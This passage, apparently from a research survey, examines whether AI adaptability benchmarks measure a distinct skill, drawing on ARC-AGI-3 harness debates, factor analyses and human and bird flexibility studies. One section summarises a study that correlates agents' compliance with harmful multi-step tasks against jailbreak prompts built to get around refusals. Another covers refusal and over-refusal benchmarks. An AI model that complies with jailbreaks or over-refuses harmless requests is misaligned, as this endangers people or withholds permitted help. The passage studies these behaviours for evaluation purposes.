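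ARC Prize originally excluded special harnesses from its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure how well a general system copes with a new problem. It argued that a score achieved with a harness built for the games partly reflects the ingenuity of the harness's human designers. It also argued that models should not get a strategy or specialised software, since people tested at the testing centre get neither.

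One of its own experiments supports this concern. Researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the full public set. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The second game may have been too hard for the model, but one would expect this contrast if the harness supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

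NVIDIA takes the opposite view, that a model is only one component of an agent. The surrounding system determines what the model remembers, which tools it can use and how it recovers from failure. On this view, testing the model without that system measures something nobody uses. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its two settings, which it uses in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex.

The comparison with people also gives OpenAI some support. Human testers could remember why an earlier move seemed promising, but a model can't if the harness deletes its reasoning after each move. Exploring a new game depends on remembering which ideas have already failed, so a model that is able to learn the game may still score low because the harness discarded what it had learned.

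According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet has proposed a middle position. He objects to harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result separately because it thinks they measure different things.

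Chollet's rule covers tailoring but not comparisons between developers. Each developer designs its own adapter, so comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5% compares the adapters as well as the models. That is useful to a customer choosing between complete products. A company that plans to put a model into its own software would learn more from the Standard scores or from a trial in that software.

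For a study of convergent validity, choosing one "correct" harness matters less than checking whether two adaptability tests still agree when the harness changes. If they agree only when both use the same harness, the harness is probably why they agree. Their agreement is better evidence of a shared skill if the same models do well on both tests with either harness.

### Near the ceiling

The adapter also makes ARC-AGI-3 less useful for comparing strong models, because their scores are now close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra's results at four reasoning settings on the semi-private games show the problem:

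| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

In the Standard harness, the scores span 24.1 points and rise steadily with effort, while with the adapter they span 1.5 points and follow no clear order. The correlation between the two columns, calculated here, is 0.14. Although these are four settings of one model rather than a sample of models, they show how little the scores with the adapter distinguish between settings. Each of the 55 games contributes about 1.8 points, so the range with the adapter is smaller than one game's contribution. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each result, so luck could account for the order with the adapter.

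Psychologists have a formula for a closely related problem, range restriction, in which a narrow sample lowers a correlation, as Campbell and Fiske noted. Suppose two tests correlate at *r* across a wide range of models, and an analyst then keeps only models whose scores on one test fall within a narrow range. If *u* is the standard deviation of that test's scores in the narrow group divided by the standard deviation in the full group, the expected correlation in the narrow group is

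r u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With *r* = 0.80 and *u* = 0.30, the numerator is 0.24 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.64 × 0.91), or about 0.65. The correlation falls to about 0.37, even though the relation between the tests has not changed. In a sample of 20 models, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.7.

The formula assumes a linear relation, with scores scattered equally around the line at every level. Given a good estimate of *u*, an analyst can also reverse the formula to estimate the correlation in the full group, but with so few models the result would be very uncertain.

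A ceiling damages a correlation in a different way from selecting a narrow group. It gives the same score to models that differ in skill, and no formula can recover those differences from the scores alone. If every model reached 100%, the correlation could not be calculated. By contrast, shrinking the scale, for example by dividing every score by ten, would leave the correlation unchanged.

ARC-AGI-3 had the reverse problem at its launch in March 2026, when the four models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. For now, scores from the Standard harness are more useful for correlations than scores from the adapter, because Claude Fable 5.2, the two Astra models and Gemini 4 Argon range from 49.8% to 81.2% on the Standard harness. This is true even if the adapter gives a fairer picture of what a model can do.

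The limit comes partly from the scoring. *momom2's shortform*, a post on an online forum, argues that the measure cannot register superhuman performance. This is largely right, because ARC Prize stops giving extra credit once an agent is 1.15 times as efficient as the baseline, and no game score can exceed 100%. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, an agent that needs 17 gets the same score as one that needs 8. The post also argues that, in practice, the measure shows little more than whether a system matches the best human. This is overstated, since the baseline is now the median tester and many results in the Standard harness are intermediate.

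A model with a perfect score on these games can also still fail at other tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard on real tasks. Harder games would separate the strongest models' scores again, and ARC Prize plans to release a successor, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. In the meantime, researchers could compare how many actions models take on levels they all complete. ARC Prize publishes replays of its test runs, so researchers could count the actions without running the models again.

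## Fifty-six benchmarks and the pull of general ability

The comparisons so far involve at most 19 models, and most involve far fewer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Meera Desai and colleagues (September 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether benchmarks with the same label agree more than benchmarks with different labels. The study excluded multi-turn tasks to limit computing costs, so it covers no test of agent adaptability. Its results still matter here because tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models in nearly the same way, and two adaptability tests could agree for the same reason.

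### Labels and rankings

Seventeen of the benchmarks test the capabilities of reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 test seven safety concepts, such as bias, privacy and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers took a short phrase from the paper that introduced each benchmark and grouped similar phrases under one label. For capability tests, they mostly used the categories of HELM, an earlier large evaluation. Among the safety tests, they labelled both one benchmark's "content safety" and another's "safety discrimination capabilities" as "safety detection". Such broad labels can group tests with different aims, so weak agreement within a group doesn't prove that any of its tests is faulty.

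The models come from 31 families, and each answered up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four, the best models scored barely higher than mid-ranked ones. On the other four, the answer format distorted the scores. The instructions for one of these called for a single-word reply, but 52 of its questions required a two-step route, such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

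For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers calculated a rank correlation across the models. They averaged these correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. To estimate the uncertainty, they recalculated the averages many times, each time drawing model families at random with replacement. They drew whole families so that three sizes of the same model would not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

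### One shared trait or two separate ones

An overall score can hide differences in which questions a model gets right. For 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the researchers also compared two ways of predicting individual answers. Both use a standard formula from psychological testing:

P(model *m* answers question *i* correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m − b_i)))

Here θ_m is the model's level on the trait and b_i is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One version gives each model a single θ for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other gives it a separate θ for each.

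Suppose model A answers 80% of arithmetic questions and 40% of history questions correctly, while model B does the reverse. If each model has a single θ for both subjects, the two look equally able and the predictions are poor in both subjects. A separate θ for each subject predicts the answers much better. If every model did about equally well in both subjects, the second value would add nothing.

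The researchers fitted both versions to 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest, so the version with two traits did not predict better just because it was more flexible. They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much the AUC rose with separate traits.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate traits |
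|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.002 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 0.016 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and refusal | 0.021 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating a reasoning test from a knowledge test helped less than separating two reasoning tests from each other. The rank correlations support the same conclusion. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the rest, capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly than those with different labels. The difference rounds to 0.00, and it was also within 0.01 of zero when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately.

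Refusal tests, which check whether a model declines harmful requests, did separate from over-refusal tests, which check whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. This supports discriminant validity in the sense that neither score could substitute for the other. But a single tendency to refuse everything would also raise one score and lower the other. The formula with one shared trait cannot represent this opposite relation, so some of the 0.062 may come from the direction of scoring rather than from a second trait.

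### Scoring format

Desai and colleagues also tested whether benchmarks agree because of how they are scored. For the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they predicted each pair's correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program matches to a key, and free answers that a language model judges. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model judged the answers, the coefficient for shared format rose to 0.526 and the one for shared concept fell to −0.058.

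The coefficients are hard to interpret because concept and format overlap heavily in this sample. A language model judged all the refusal benchmarks except one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so using a judge and testing refusal are almost the same variable. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. This suggests that format affects the rankings, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

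The bias benchmarks give cleaner evidence because several of them score gender and race separately, so the concept can change while the method stays the same. On average, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. A model's gender-bias score on one test therefore predicted its race-bias score on that test far better than its gender-bias score on other tests. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, sharing a method raised correlations more than sharing a construct did.

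Adaptability tests differ in format too, so two that both require an exact final state, for example, could agree partly because of that requirement.

### Testing whether a benchmark has the wrong label

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question cannot be answered. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly about missing information, and BBQ's accuracy score counts both as the same error.

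To find out which label fits better, Desai and colleagues used a relabelling statistic:

average |correlation| with tests of the proposed concept − average |correlation| with other tests of the current concept

The bars mean that the sign of each correlation doesn't matter. A positive result favours the proposed label over the current one. For BBQ accuracy, with reasoning as the proposed label and bias as the current one, the statistic was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, was used to check that the method doesn't relabel every benchmark as a capability test. The results for three capability labels ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, so OR-Bench kept its current label.

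The BBQ result may be because BBQ accuracy depends on reasoning, as the example suggests. But the bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so almost any of them would have a low average correlation with the rest, which could also explain the result. The statistic compares two labels and does not measure whether the benchmarks under either label agree with one another.

A researcher could run the same test on a new adaptability benchmark in four steps:

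1. Choose several established adaptability tests and several tests of a plausible alternative, such as ordinary terminal skill.
2. Run the same models on all of them with the same settings.
3. Calculate the statistic, and resample model families to obtain an interval.
4. Repeat the calculation for other alternatives, such as search and planning, and for a benchmark whose label is not in doubt.

Suppose the new benchmark correlates at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 with three adaptability tests, and at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 with three ordinary terminal tests. The averages are 0.60 and 0.75, so the statistic is 0.15, as large as BBQ's. The benchmark would probably be another terminal test, despite its claim to test adaptability. If the three adaptability tests hardly correlated with one another, though, the researcher should find out why before drawing that conclusion.

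Gaia2 allows a crude version of this calculation. Its Adaptability score correlates at 0.91 with Noise and at 0.98 with Execution. If Execution is the only alternative, the statistic is 0.07, which supports relabelling. If the alternative is "ordinary phone skills" and also includes Search, which correlates at 0.77, the average drops to about 0.87 and the statistic to −0.03. As with Gaia2's partial correlations, the result depends on the comparison tests, so the researcher should choose them before seeing any scores.

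### Why general ability makes agreement cheap

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for general ability, which may drive scores on many benchmarks whatever those benchmarks are about. Its effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each test score is a mixture of general ability and something unique to that test. A test's loading, λ, is its correlation with general ability. The correlation between tests *i* and *j* is then

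r_ij = λ_i × λ_j

Two tests with loadings of 0.89 would correlate at about 0.79, the average correlation among the twelve benchmarks that Zhu studied, even if they had nothing in common beyond general ability. This applies to two adaptability tests, and also to an adaptability test and an algebra test.

A small skill shared by the adaptability tests would be hard to detect against this background. If general ability explained 80% of the variance in every test, and a specific capacity to adapt explained another 5% in the adaptability tests, two adaptability tests would correlate at 0.85, while an adaptability test and a test of something else would correlate at 0.80. By the sample-size formula from the discussion of AgentHop, a researcher would need about 635 models in each of two independent samples to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Fewer models would be enough if the same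 ones took every test.

### Factor models and model size

A latent factor model extends this calculation to several abilities at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

x = L f + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, and f is the list of its levels on a smaller number of unobserved abilities, called factors. L is a table of loadings, which are measures of how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score that no factor explains. If adaptability were a distinct capacity, two adaptability tests would both have high loadings on one factor, and other tests would have low loadings on it.

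The largest factor may not be an ability at all. Larger language models do better on most tests, so a factor model that ignores size can produce a "general ability" that mostly tracks the number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training). Kearns calls the proposed remedy the structured capabilities model. It relates size to scores in three steps:

1. It adjusts each score for guessing and for the S-shaped curve along which accuracy usually rises with size. On a question with two options, a rise from 95% to 99% then counts for 1.7 units and a rise from 75% to 95% for 2.2.
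2. It predicts each of a model's capabilities from the logarithm of its size and leaves a remainder, because models of equal size can differ in capability.
3. It predicts the adjusted scores from the capabilities and leaves a separate error for each test.

Size therefore influences capabilities without being one, and a badly worded test affects only its own error term.

Kearns applied the model to 4,395 open models and 19 sets of difficult reasoning questions. Before any factor analysis, the average correlation between the sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what model size predicted, so most of the agreement remained. The factor models gave the following results, with each share measured against the variance that the tests have in common.

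| Version | Size included | Scores adjusted | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | No | No | 72%, 16% |
| Adjusted scores only | No | Yes | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns presents the structured model as removing a dominant factor that stood in for size. The middle row weakens that interpretation, because adjusting the scores was enough to split the dominant factor and adding size hardly changed the shares. Size also still explains between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the structured model's three large factors. The model does describe the data with a better balance of accuracy and complexity, according to two standard measures.

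The gain in prediction is uncertain. When Kearns withheld each set of questions in turn and predicted the highest scores on it, the structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components. It predicted better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

The curved relation between ability and accuracy matters for AGNI too, because several models score near the maximum on its original tasks. Adjusting the scores before comparing models might change which ones seem to adapt well.

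### How much one dimension explains

Developers rarely publish the sizes of leading models, so in recent studies researchers often start by measuring how much of the variation in scores lies along a single dimension. The usual tool is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance. Factor analysis, a related method, is designed to set aside the variance unique to each test.

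| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 common benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks, including agent tasks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 common benchmarks | 75% |
| *CogBattery* (2026) | 54 | Tasks modelled on human cognitive tests | 39% |

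Krakauer reports that the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in human test batteries. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different methods and different numbers of tests. If all *p* tests correlated equally at *r*, the first component's share would be (1 + (*p* − 1)*r*) / *p*. Even if the tests were unrelated, that share would be 20% in a battery of five and about 8% in a battery of twelve.

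*CogBattery* shows that one dimension does not always dominate test scores. Its first component explains only 39% of the variance, although it correlates at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Common benchmarks may be more alike because developers train for all of them, or because many consist of hard academic questions. The low share doesn't mean that the tasks form neatly separate abilities. *CogBattery*'s working-memory tasks correlated at only 0.08 in models, compared with 0.32 in people, and unreliable scores do not explain the difference.

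The share may also change over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later figure comes from four models, and Krakauer warns that they cannot establish a second dimension. Strong models were also close to the maximum score on some benchmarks, which would weaken the correlations even if the structure of ability had not changed.

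Krakauer distinguishes between general ability as a statistical summary and general ability as a cause. A first component that explains 90% of the variance establishes only the summary. The cause might be one mechanism that all tasks use, shared training data, or later models being better at everything. What an analyst removes when taking general ability out of an adaptability score depends on this distinction.

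### Whether to remove general ability

The case for removing general ability from the scores is that it otherwise hides anything more specific that the tests share. Desai and colleagues suggest that future studies predict each benchmark's scores from the first principal component and compare the residuals. If the residuals of two adaptability tests were still correlated, and more strongly than those of other tests, the two tests would share something beyond general ability.

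Zhu tried a version of this with release dates. Release date explained about half the variance in the largest factor (R² = 0.505), and adjusting every score for date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu stresses that this also removes real progress, because newer models benefit from better data and training. The adjustment would therefore remove a gain in adaptability that came steadily with newer models.

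This is the main objection to any such correction, and it is especially serious for adaptability. A model that notices its mistakes and tries another approach will do better on programming, search and mathematics. General ability may therefore consist partly of adaptability. Suppose two adaptability tests correlate at 0.81 with each other and at 0.90 with a general index. The partial correlation, which holds the index fixed, is exactly zero:

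(0.81 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (1 − 0.90²) = 0

The tests may measure only general ability. Or adaptability may be the main reason some models do well at everything, in which case both tests measure adaptability well and the correction has removed it. The correlations would be the same in either case.

An experiment can distinguish adaptability from general ability better than a correction can. In Singh and colleagues' training experiment, practice on AGNI's changed tasks improved success on changed tasks and almost nothing else. Whatever improved was therefore at least partly separable from general ability, though it may have been only familiarity with AGNI's kinds of change.

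The correction also has technical problems. Removing a large shared component leaves a less reliable score, as it can with the adaptation gap. If a test has a reliability of 0.95 and general ability explains 80% of its variance, the reliability of the remainder is (0.95 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.75, even if the general index contains no error. And because the first component is built from the same tests, the remainders must cancel out across the battery, which tends to make them negatively correlated. With *p* tests, equal loadings and equally variable remainders, their average correlation is −1 / (*p* − 1), or −0.25 for five tests. A correlation of zero between the remainders of two adaptability tests would then be above average, so it wouldn't show that the tests share nothing beyond general ability. Building the general index from tests outside the comparison avoids this second problem.

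Zhu's results also show that other dimensions can be useful even when a single factor dominates. The four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use formed no factor of their own. But when Zhu withheld one of them and predicted it from the other eleven benchmarks, three factors predicted it better than one. Squared error fell by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. The improvement held for linear methods, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees. An adaptability test could similarly fail to form its own factor and still contain information that a general index misses.

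The uncorrected score is usually the relevant one for someone choosing a model, because they benefit from successful adaptation whatever its source. The corrected score matters when a developer claims that a test measures something other tests do not. Reporting both scores, along with the index used for the correction, would let readers see how much that claim depends on the correction.

### Agreement that survived the correction

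In one case, tests of agent safety still agreed after researchers controlled for a measure of ability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, including AgentHarm, which asks an agent to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. They compared AgentHarm with a separate test that gives models forbidden requests inside three "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

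AgentHarm safety correlated with jailbreak safety at 0.72 across 19 models, after controlling for scores on two tests of academic knowledge. The 95% interval, from resampling model developers, was 0.17 to 0.97. The other safety benchmarks had no clear relation with jailbreak safety, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.21.

Wang and colleagues interpret the 0.72 as convergent evidence about compliance with harmful requests, which both tests measure, rather than about general safety. Both tests also use OpenAI models as graders. Two models could not complete AgentHarm's tool use at all, and giving both a high safety score widens the interval to between −0.22 and 0.90. AgentHarm also counts an agent as safe if it tries to do harm and fails, so incompetence can improve its score. Controlling for knowledge questions may not fully remove this effect, because they do not measure skill with tools.

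Jailbreak safety differs from adaptability mainly in that it had almost no relation to knowledge (a correlation of 0.08), so the correction removed little. Adaptability scores rise with ordinary skill, so a similar correction would remove much more, and the audit gives no reason to expect that a correlation of 0.72 would remain.

Its other results show that correlations from small samples can be misleading. Among the first seven models, AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless records of agent behaviour, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, the same number of models as in AGNI's comparisons, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

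### A fully crossed study of simulated people

No study has yet measured several parts of adaptability with several methods each. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, did this for personality. They asked language models to play particular people, or personas, and measured six traits, including assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination, by three methods each. Each persona filled in a questionnaire about itself, chose what to do in 30 described situations, and wrote free answers that another language model scored.

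The test-takers in this matrix are the personas, not the models. The main sample was 75 fictional characters and public figures. Zhang and colleagues combined five ways of describing each persona with four models to play it, which gave 20 matrices. Each matrix had six traits and three pairs of methods, so there were 360 validity correlations in all to check against three of Campbell and Fiske's criteria.

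| Requirement for the same trait measured by two methods | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Correlation clearly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than for different traits measured by different methods | 79% |
| Higher than for different traits measured by the same method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

On two further sets of 100 personas, based on real conversations with chatbots, 75% and 63% passed all three. An analyst who checked only convergence would have accepted nearly everything in the main sample, including the 31% of correlations that failed a discriminant check. The failures were concentrated in certain traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time, but for creative imagination, the correlation between methods exceeded the correlations with other traits measured by the same method in only 18% of tests. An overall pass rate for adaptability could similarly hide the fact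 that researchers can measure one part of it well but not another.

The same model produced all three measurements of a persona, and Zhang and colleagues note that they cannot rule out a shared style of answering. In four of the 20 matrices, the prompt stated the persona's traits outright, which made consistent answers easier. A respectful persona is also not simply a better persona, so the study has no equivalent of general ability to raise all the scores together. This makes the traits easier to separate.

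The design would still transfer to adaptability. Researchers could measure noticing a change, finding its cause, revising a plan and learning unknown rules, each in a terminal, on a simulated phone and in a grid game. Those 12 tests would give 12 validity correlations, one for each ability in each pair of settings. Test-takers would be harder to find. Zhang and colleagues could create a new persona by writing a prompt, but a new independent model requires a new round of training, usually by a different developer.

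## Adaptability tests compared in people and animals

Psychologists and biologists have compared measures of adaptability in people, birds and apes, sometimes with hundreds of independent test-takers. In *Adaptive performance*, Stokes, Schneider and Lyons (2010) studied 275 people who worked in teams of five on a computer task with a series of disruptions. They recorded task scores after the disruptions and asked people to rate their own and their teammates' adaptability. The scores and ratings correlated at 0.47, so they shared about 22% of their variance.

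### Why 0.47 counted as weak

Some analysts would call this correlation of 0.47 a success. It is clearly above zero, as Campbell and Fiske's first criterion requires, even though a task score and a teammate's opinion have little method in common. The two kinds of measure also had fairly similar patterns of correlation in the study's multitrait-multimethod matrix. Some of the unexplained variance must be random error. If both measures had a reliability of 0.70, the correlation corrected for this error would be 0.67.

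Stokes and colleagues set a harder standard by asking whether findings from one kind of measure also hold for the other, since earlier researchers had used both to study what makes people adaptable. A correlation of 0.47 between the two measures doesn't guarantee this. If a personality trait correlates at 0.30 with rated adaptability, its correlation with the task scores could be anywhere from −0.70 to 0.98. The researchers therefore warned that earlier findings might apply only to the measure that produced them.

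The two measures would also often rank people differently. If both are roughly normally distributed, they put two people in the same order of adaptability about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The 275 people were in 55 teams, and teammates affect one another's results, so the observations are not fully independent. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.56 for the correlation, which understates the uncertainty. Treating each team as one observation widens the interval to between 0.23 and 0.65.

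### Three tests of controlling an unknown system

Tests of complex problem solving measure how well people work out an unfamiliar system and then control it. This task is closer to learning the hidden rules of AdaExploreBench or ARC-AGI-3 than to recovering from a broken tool. In a typical problem from MicroDYN, one of these tests, a person varies the doses of two medicines to find out how each affects two symptoms, then tries to bring the symptoms under control.

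In *A multitrait-multimethod study of assessment instruments for complex problem solving*, Greiff, Fischer and colleagues (2013) gave 339 German university students three tests, MicroDYN, the Genetics Lab and MicroFIN. The Genetics Lab is similar to MicroDYN but simpler, with each input either on or off. MicroFIN uses imaginary devices that move between distinct states, as a ticket machine does. Each test separately measured how much students learned about a system and how well they controlled it. The students also completed patterns in a reasoning test and reported their school grades.

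The researchers estimated how much of each measure reflected a trait common to all the tests, a share they call consistency. It was mostly between 0.50 and 0.60. If a common trait accounts for 55% of the reliable variance in each of two tests, and nothing else connects them, their error-free scores correlate at √(0.55 × 0.55) = 0.55. This is not far above the correlation of 0.47 between ratings and task scores, which isn't corrected for random error, yet Greiff and colleagues judged the convergence sufficient. There is no fixed threshold for success. A consistency of 0.55 is good evidence that the tests measure something in common, but they aren't interchangeable.

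*Assessment of Problem Solving Skills by means of Multiple Complex Systems* (Fischer, 2015), a thesis by one of the study's authors, reports that MicroFIN's problems overlapped with the general trait about as much as they overlapped only with one another. The overlap found only among these problems might come from knowledge about the particular devices or from skill at choosing strategies.

Earlier tests had agreed much less. They were long, realistic simulations, such as running a business or a power plant, and a person could complete only a few. Fischer cites a 1999 study by Süß in which three of these simulations correlated with one another at only 0.22 to 0.38, and mostly more strongly with intelligence, at 0.35 to 0.46. MicroDYN's designers replaced one long problem with up to twelve short ones of about five minutes each, which made the scores much more reliable but the test narrower.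 For example, a person explores the system in one phase and controls it in another, so the test does not measure how well people decide when to stop exploring.

The evidence that complex problem solving differs from other abilities depends on which abilities it is compared with. Reasoning predicted knowledge with a standardised coefficient of 0.49 and control with one of 0.53, which leaves more than 70% of the variance in each unexplained. But Fischer also compared MicroDYN with ordinary written problems that supply all the information at the start, using the same students and 577 high-school pupils, and found correlations between 0.73 and 0.77. People who did well at MicroDYN mostly also did well at problems with nothing to explore, even though interactive exploration was supposed to set MicroDYN apart. Gaia2's Adaptability score likewise looked distinct when compared with Search, but much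 less so when compared with Execution.

The researchers also compared test results with school grades. After they controlled for reasoning, complex problem solving still predicted grades in natural science (a coefficient of 0.22), but not in social science. A skill that appears general across three tests may therefore help only in some subjects.

### Separating the drop from the recovery

The scores in these studies combine several parts of adaptation. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, separated them with a task-change design. People practise a complex decision-making task, the task changes without warning, and they continue. The researchers then describe each person's results with four quantities. A simple version of the model is

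score = a + b × t + c × D + d × R

Here *t* counts the trials since the start. *D* is 0 before the change and 1 after it. *R* is 0 until the first changed trial and then rises by one with each further trial. The quantities to estimate are:

- *a*, the basic level of performance
- *b*, the rate of learning before the change
- *c*, the immediate drop, measured from where the earlier trend would have led (transition adaptation)
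- *d*, the difference between the rates of learning after and before the change (reacquisition adaptation)

In this invented example, two agents perform identically until the change:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before the change | 40, 44, 48, 52, 56, 60 | 40, 44, 48, 52, 56, 60 |
| Scores after the change | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| Average after the change | 50 | 50 |
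| Immediate drop (*c*) | −34 | −14 |
| Difference in learning rate (*d*) | +6 | −4 |

Without the change, both agents would have been on course to score 64 on the next trial. Agent A's score falls much further than Agent B's, but Agent A relearns the task quickly, while Agent B never improves. An adaptation gap calculated from average scores would be the same for both. Agent B would be the better choice for one short job after a change, and Agent A for a long project.

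Two tests could therefore disagree because one stops soon after the change and the other continues longer. Other features of the situation matter too. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type*, a later study that uses the same kind of model, argues that the link between general mental ability and adaptive performance depends on the type of goal people are pursuing, and that this link may shift as they gain experience of unexpected changes.

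AdaExploreBench already has a suitable structure, because its hidden rule changes partway through a series of batches. Scores for each batch could show whether agents' performance dropped sharply and recovered or stayed slightly worse throughout, which the overall averages cannot show. Researchers could also estimate the drop more precisely for an agent than for a person, because an agent with no memory of earlier runs can meet the same surprise hundreds of times, while a person can meet it only once.

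### Training grackles to change their minds

Biologists who study behavioural flexibility, the ability to change behaviour when circumstances change, often use reversal learning. An animal learns that food is always in one of two places, then the researcher moves the food to the other place and counts the trials until the animal switches. Another common test is a puzzle box with several ways to reach food. Once the animal has mastered one way, the researcher blocks it and times how long the animal takes to try another.

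If two tests both measure flexibility, animals that are quick at one should be quick at the other. Logan (2016), in *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird*, found no correlation between two measures of flexibility in great-tailed grackles, a species that has spread rapidly across the United States. Reversal learning is also not consistently related to how fast birds solve new problems. *How far will a behaviourally flexible invasive bird go to innovate?* reports that Indian mynas and Florida scrub-jays that learn reversals quickly are slower to solve problems, and that four other species show no correlation.

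Logan, Lukas and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral flexibility is manipulable and it improves flexibility and innovativeness*, trained one skill and looked for a change in another, rather than only correlating the two. They caught wild grackles in Arizona and randomly assigned them to two groups. In the training, food moved back and forth between a light grey and a dark grey tube until the bird passed two reversals in a row within 50 trials each. Eight birds completed it. Eleven control birds had one reversal and then spent a similar number of trials with two yellow tubes that both held food. The trained birds needed a median of 75 trials for their first reversal and 40 for their last, while the control birds needed 70 for their only one.

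The birds then tried two puzzle boxes, one made of plastic and one carved from a log, each with four ways to reach food. Each comparison included 11 to 15 birds.

| | Plastic box | Wooden box |
|---|---|---|
| Did trained birds switch to a new way faster than control birds? | Yes | No difference |
| Did trained birds solve more of the four ways? | No difference | Yes, 1.2 more on average |
| Did birds with a quick last reversal switch faster? | Yes | No correlation |
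| Did birds with a quick last reversal solve more ways? | Yes | Unclear |
| Did birds with a quick first reversal switch faster? | Yes | No, they switched more slowly |

Training on the tubes therefore seems to have improved performance on both boxes, but in a different respect on each. This is some evidence of a shared ability, since a puzzle box looks nothing like a pair of tubes. The bird study is a harder test of transfer than Singh and colleagues' training experiment, in which one language model designed the changes for both training and evaluation. But with so few birds, the pattern could be partly chance. When the researchers removed a single bird as a check, the link between a quick last reversal and the number of ways a bird solved the plastic box was no longer clear.

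The two boxes may not measure the same thing. Across the six birds with results for both, switching speeds on the two boxes correlated at 0.74 (89% interval 0.02 to 0.95). Logan and colleagues analysed the boxes separately because the correlation was not statistically significant. That was cautious, but six birds are too few to show that the boxes differ.

Changing the equipment had a larger effect. The researchers also ran the reversal task on a touchscreen, where birds chose between two shapes instead of two tubes. The four birds that tried it needed hundreds more trials to learn each preference. Grackles had managed a different task on the same screen, so the screen alone does not explain the difficulty. The researchers concluded that the two versions did not measure the same construct in this species, and stopped using the touchscreen partway through the study.

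They reported this openly, but the decision also removed the method that agreed least with the others from their comparisons. A matrix for AI agents would look better than it should if researchers left out every harness in which models did unexpectedly badly.

### Consistent birds, uncertain construct

McCune, Blaisdell and colleagues (2023), in *Using repeatability of performance within and across contexts to validate measures*, calculated repeatability for the same project's birds. Repeatability is the share of all variation in performance that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It would be 1 if each bird's performance never varied, and 0 if the birds did not differ consistently from one another.

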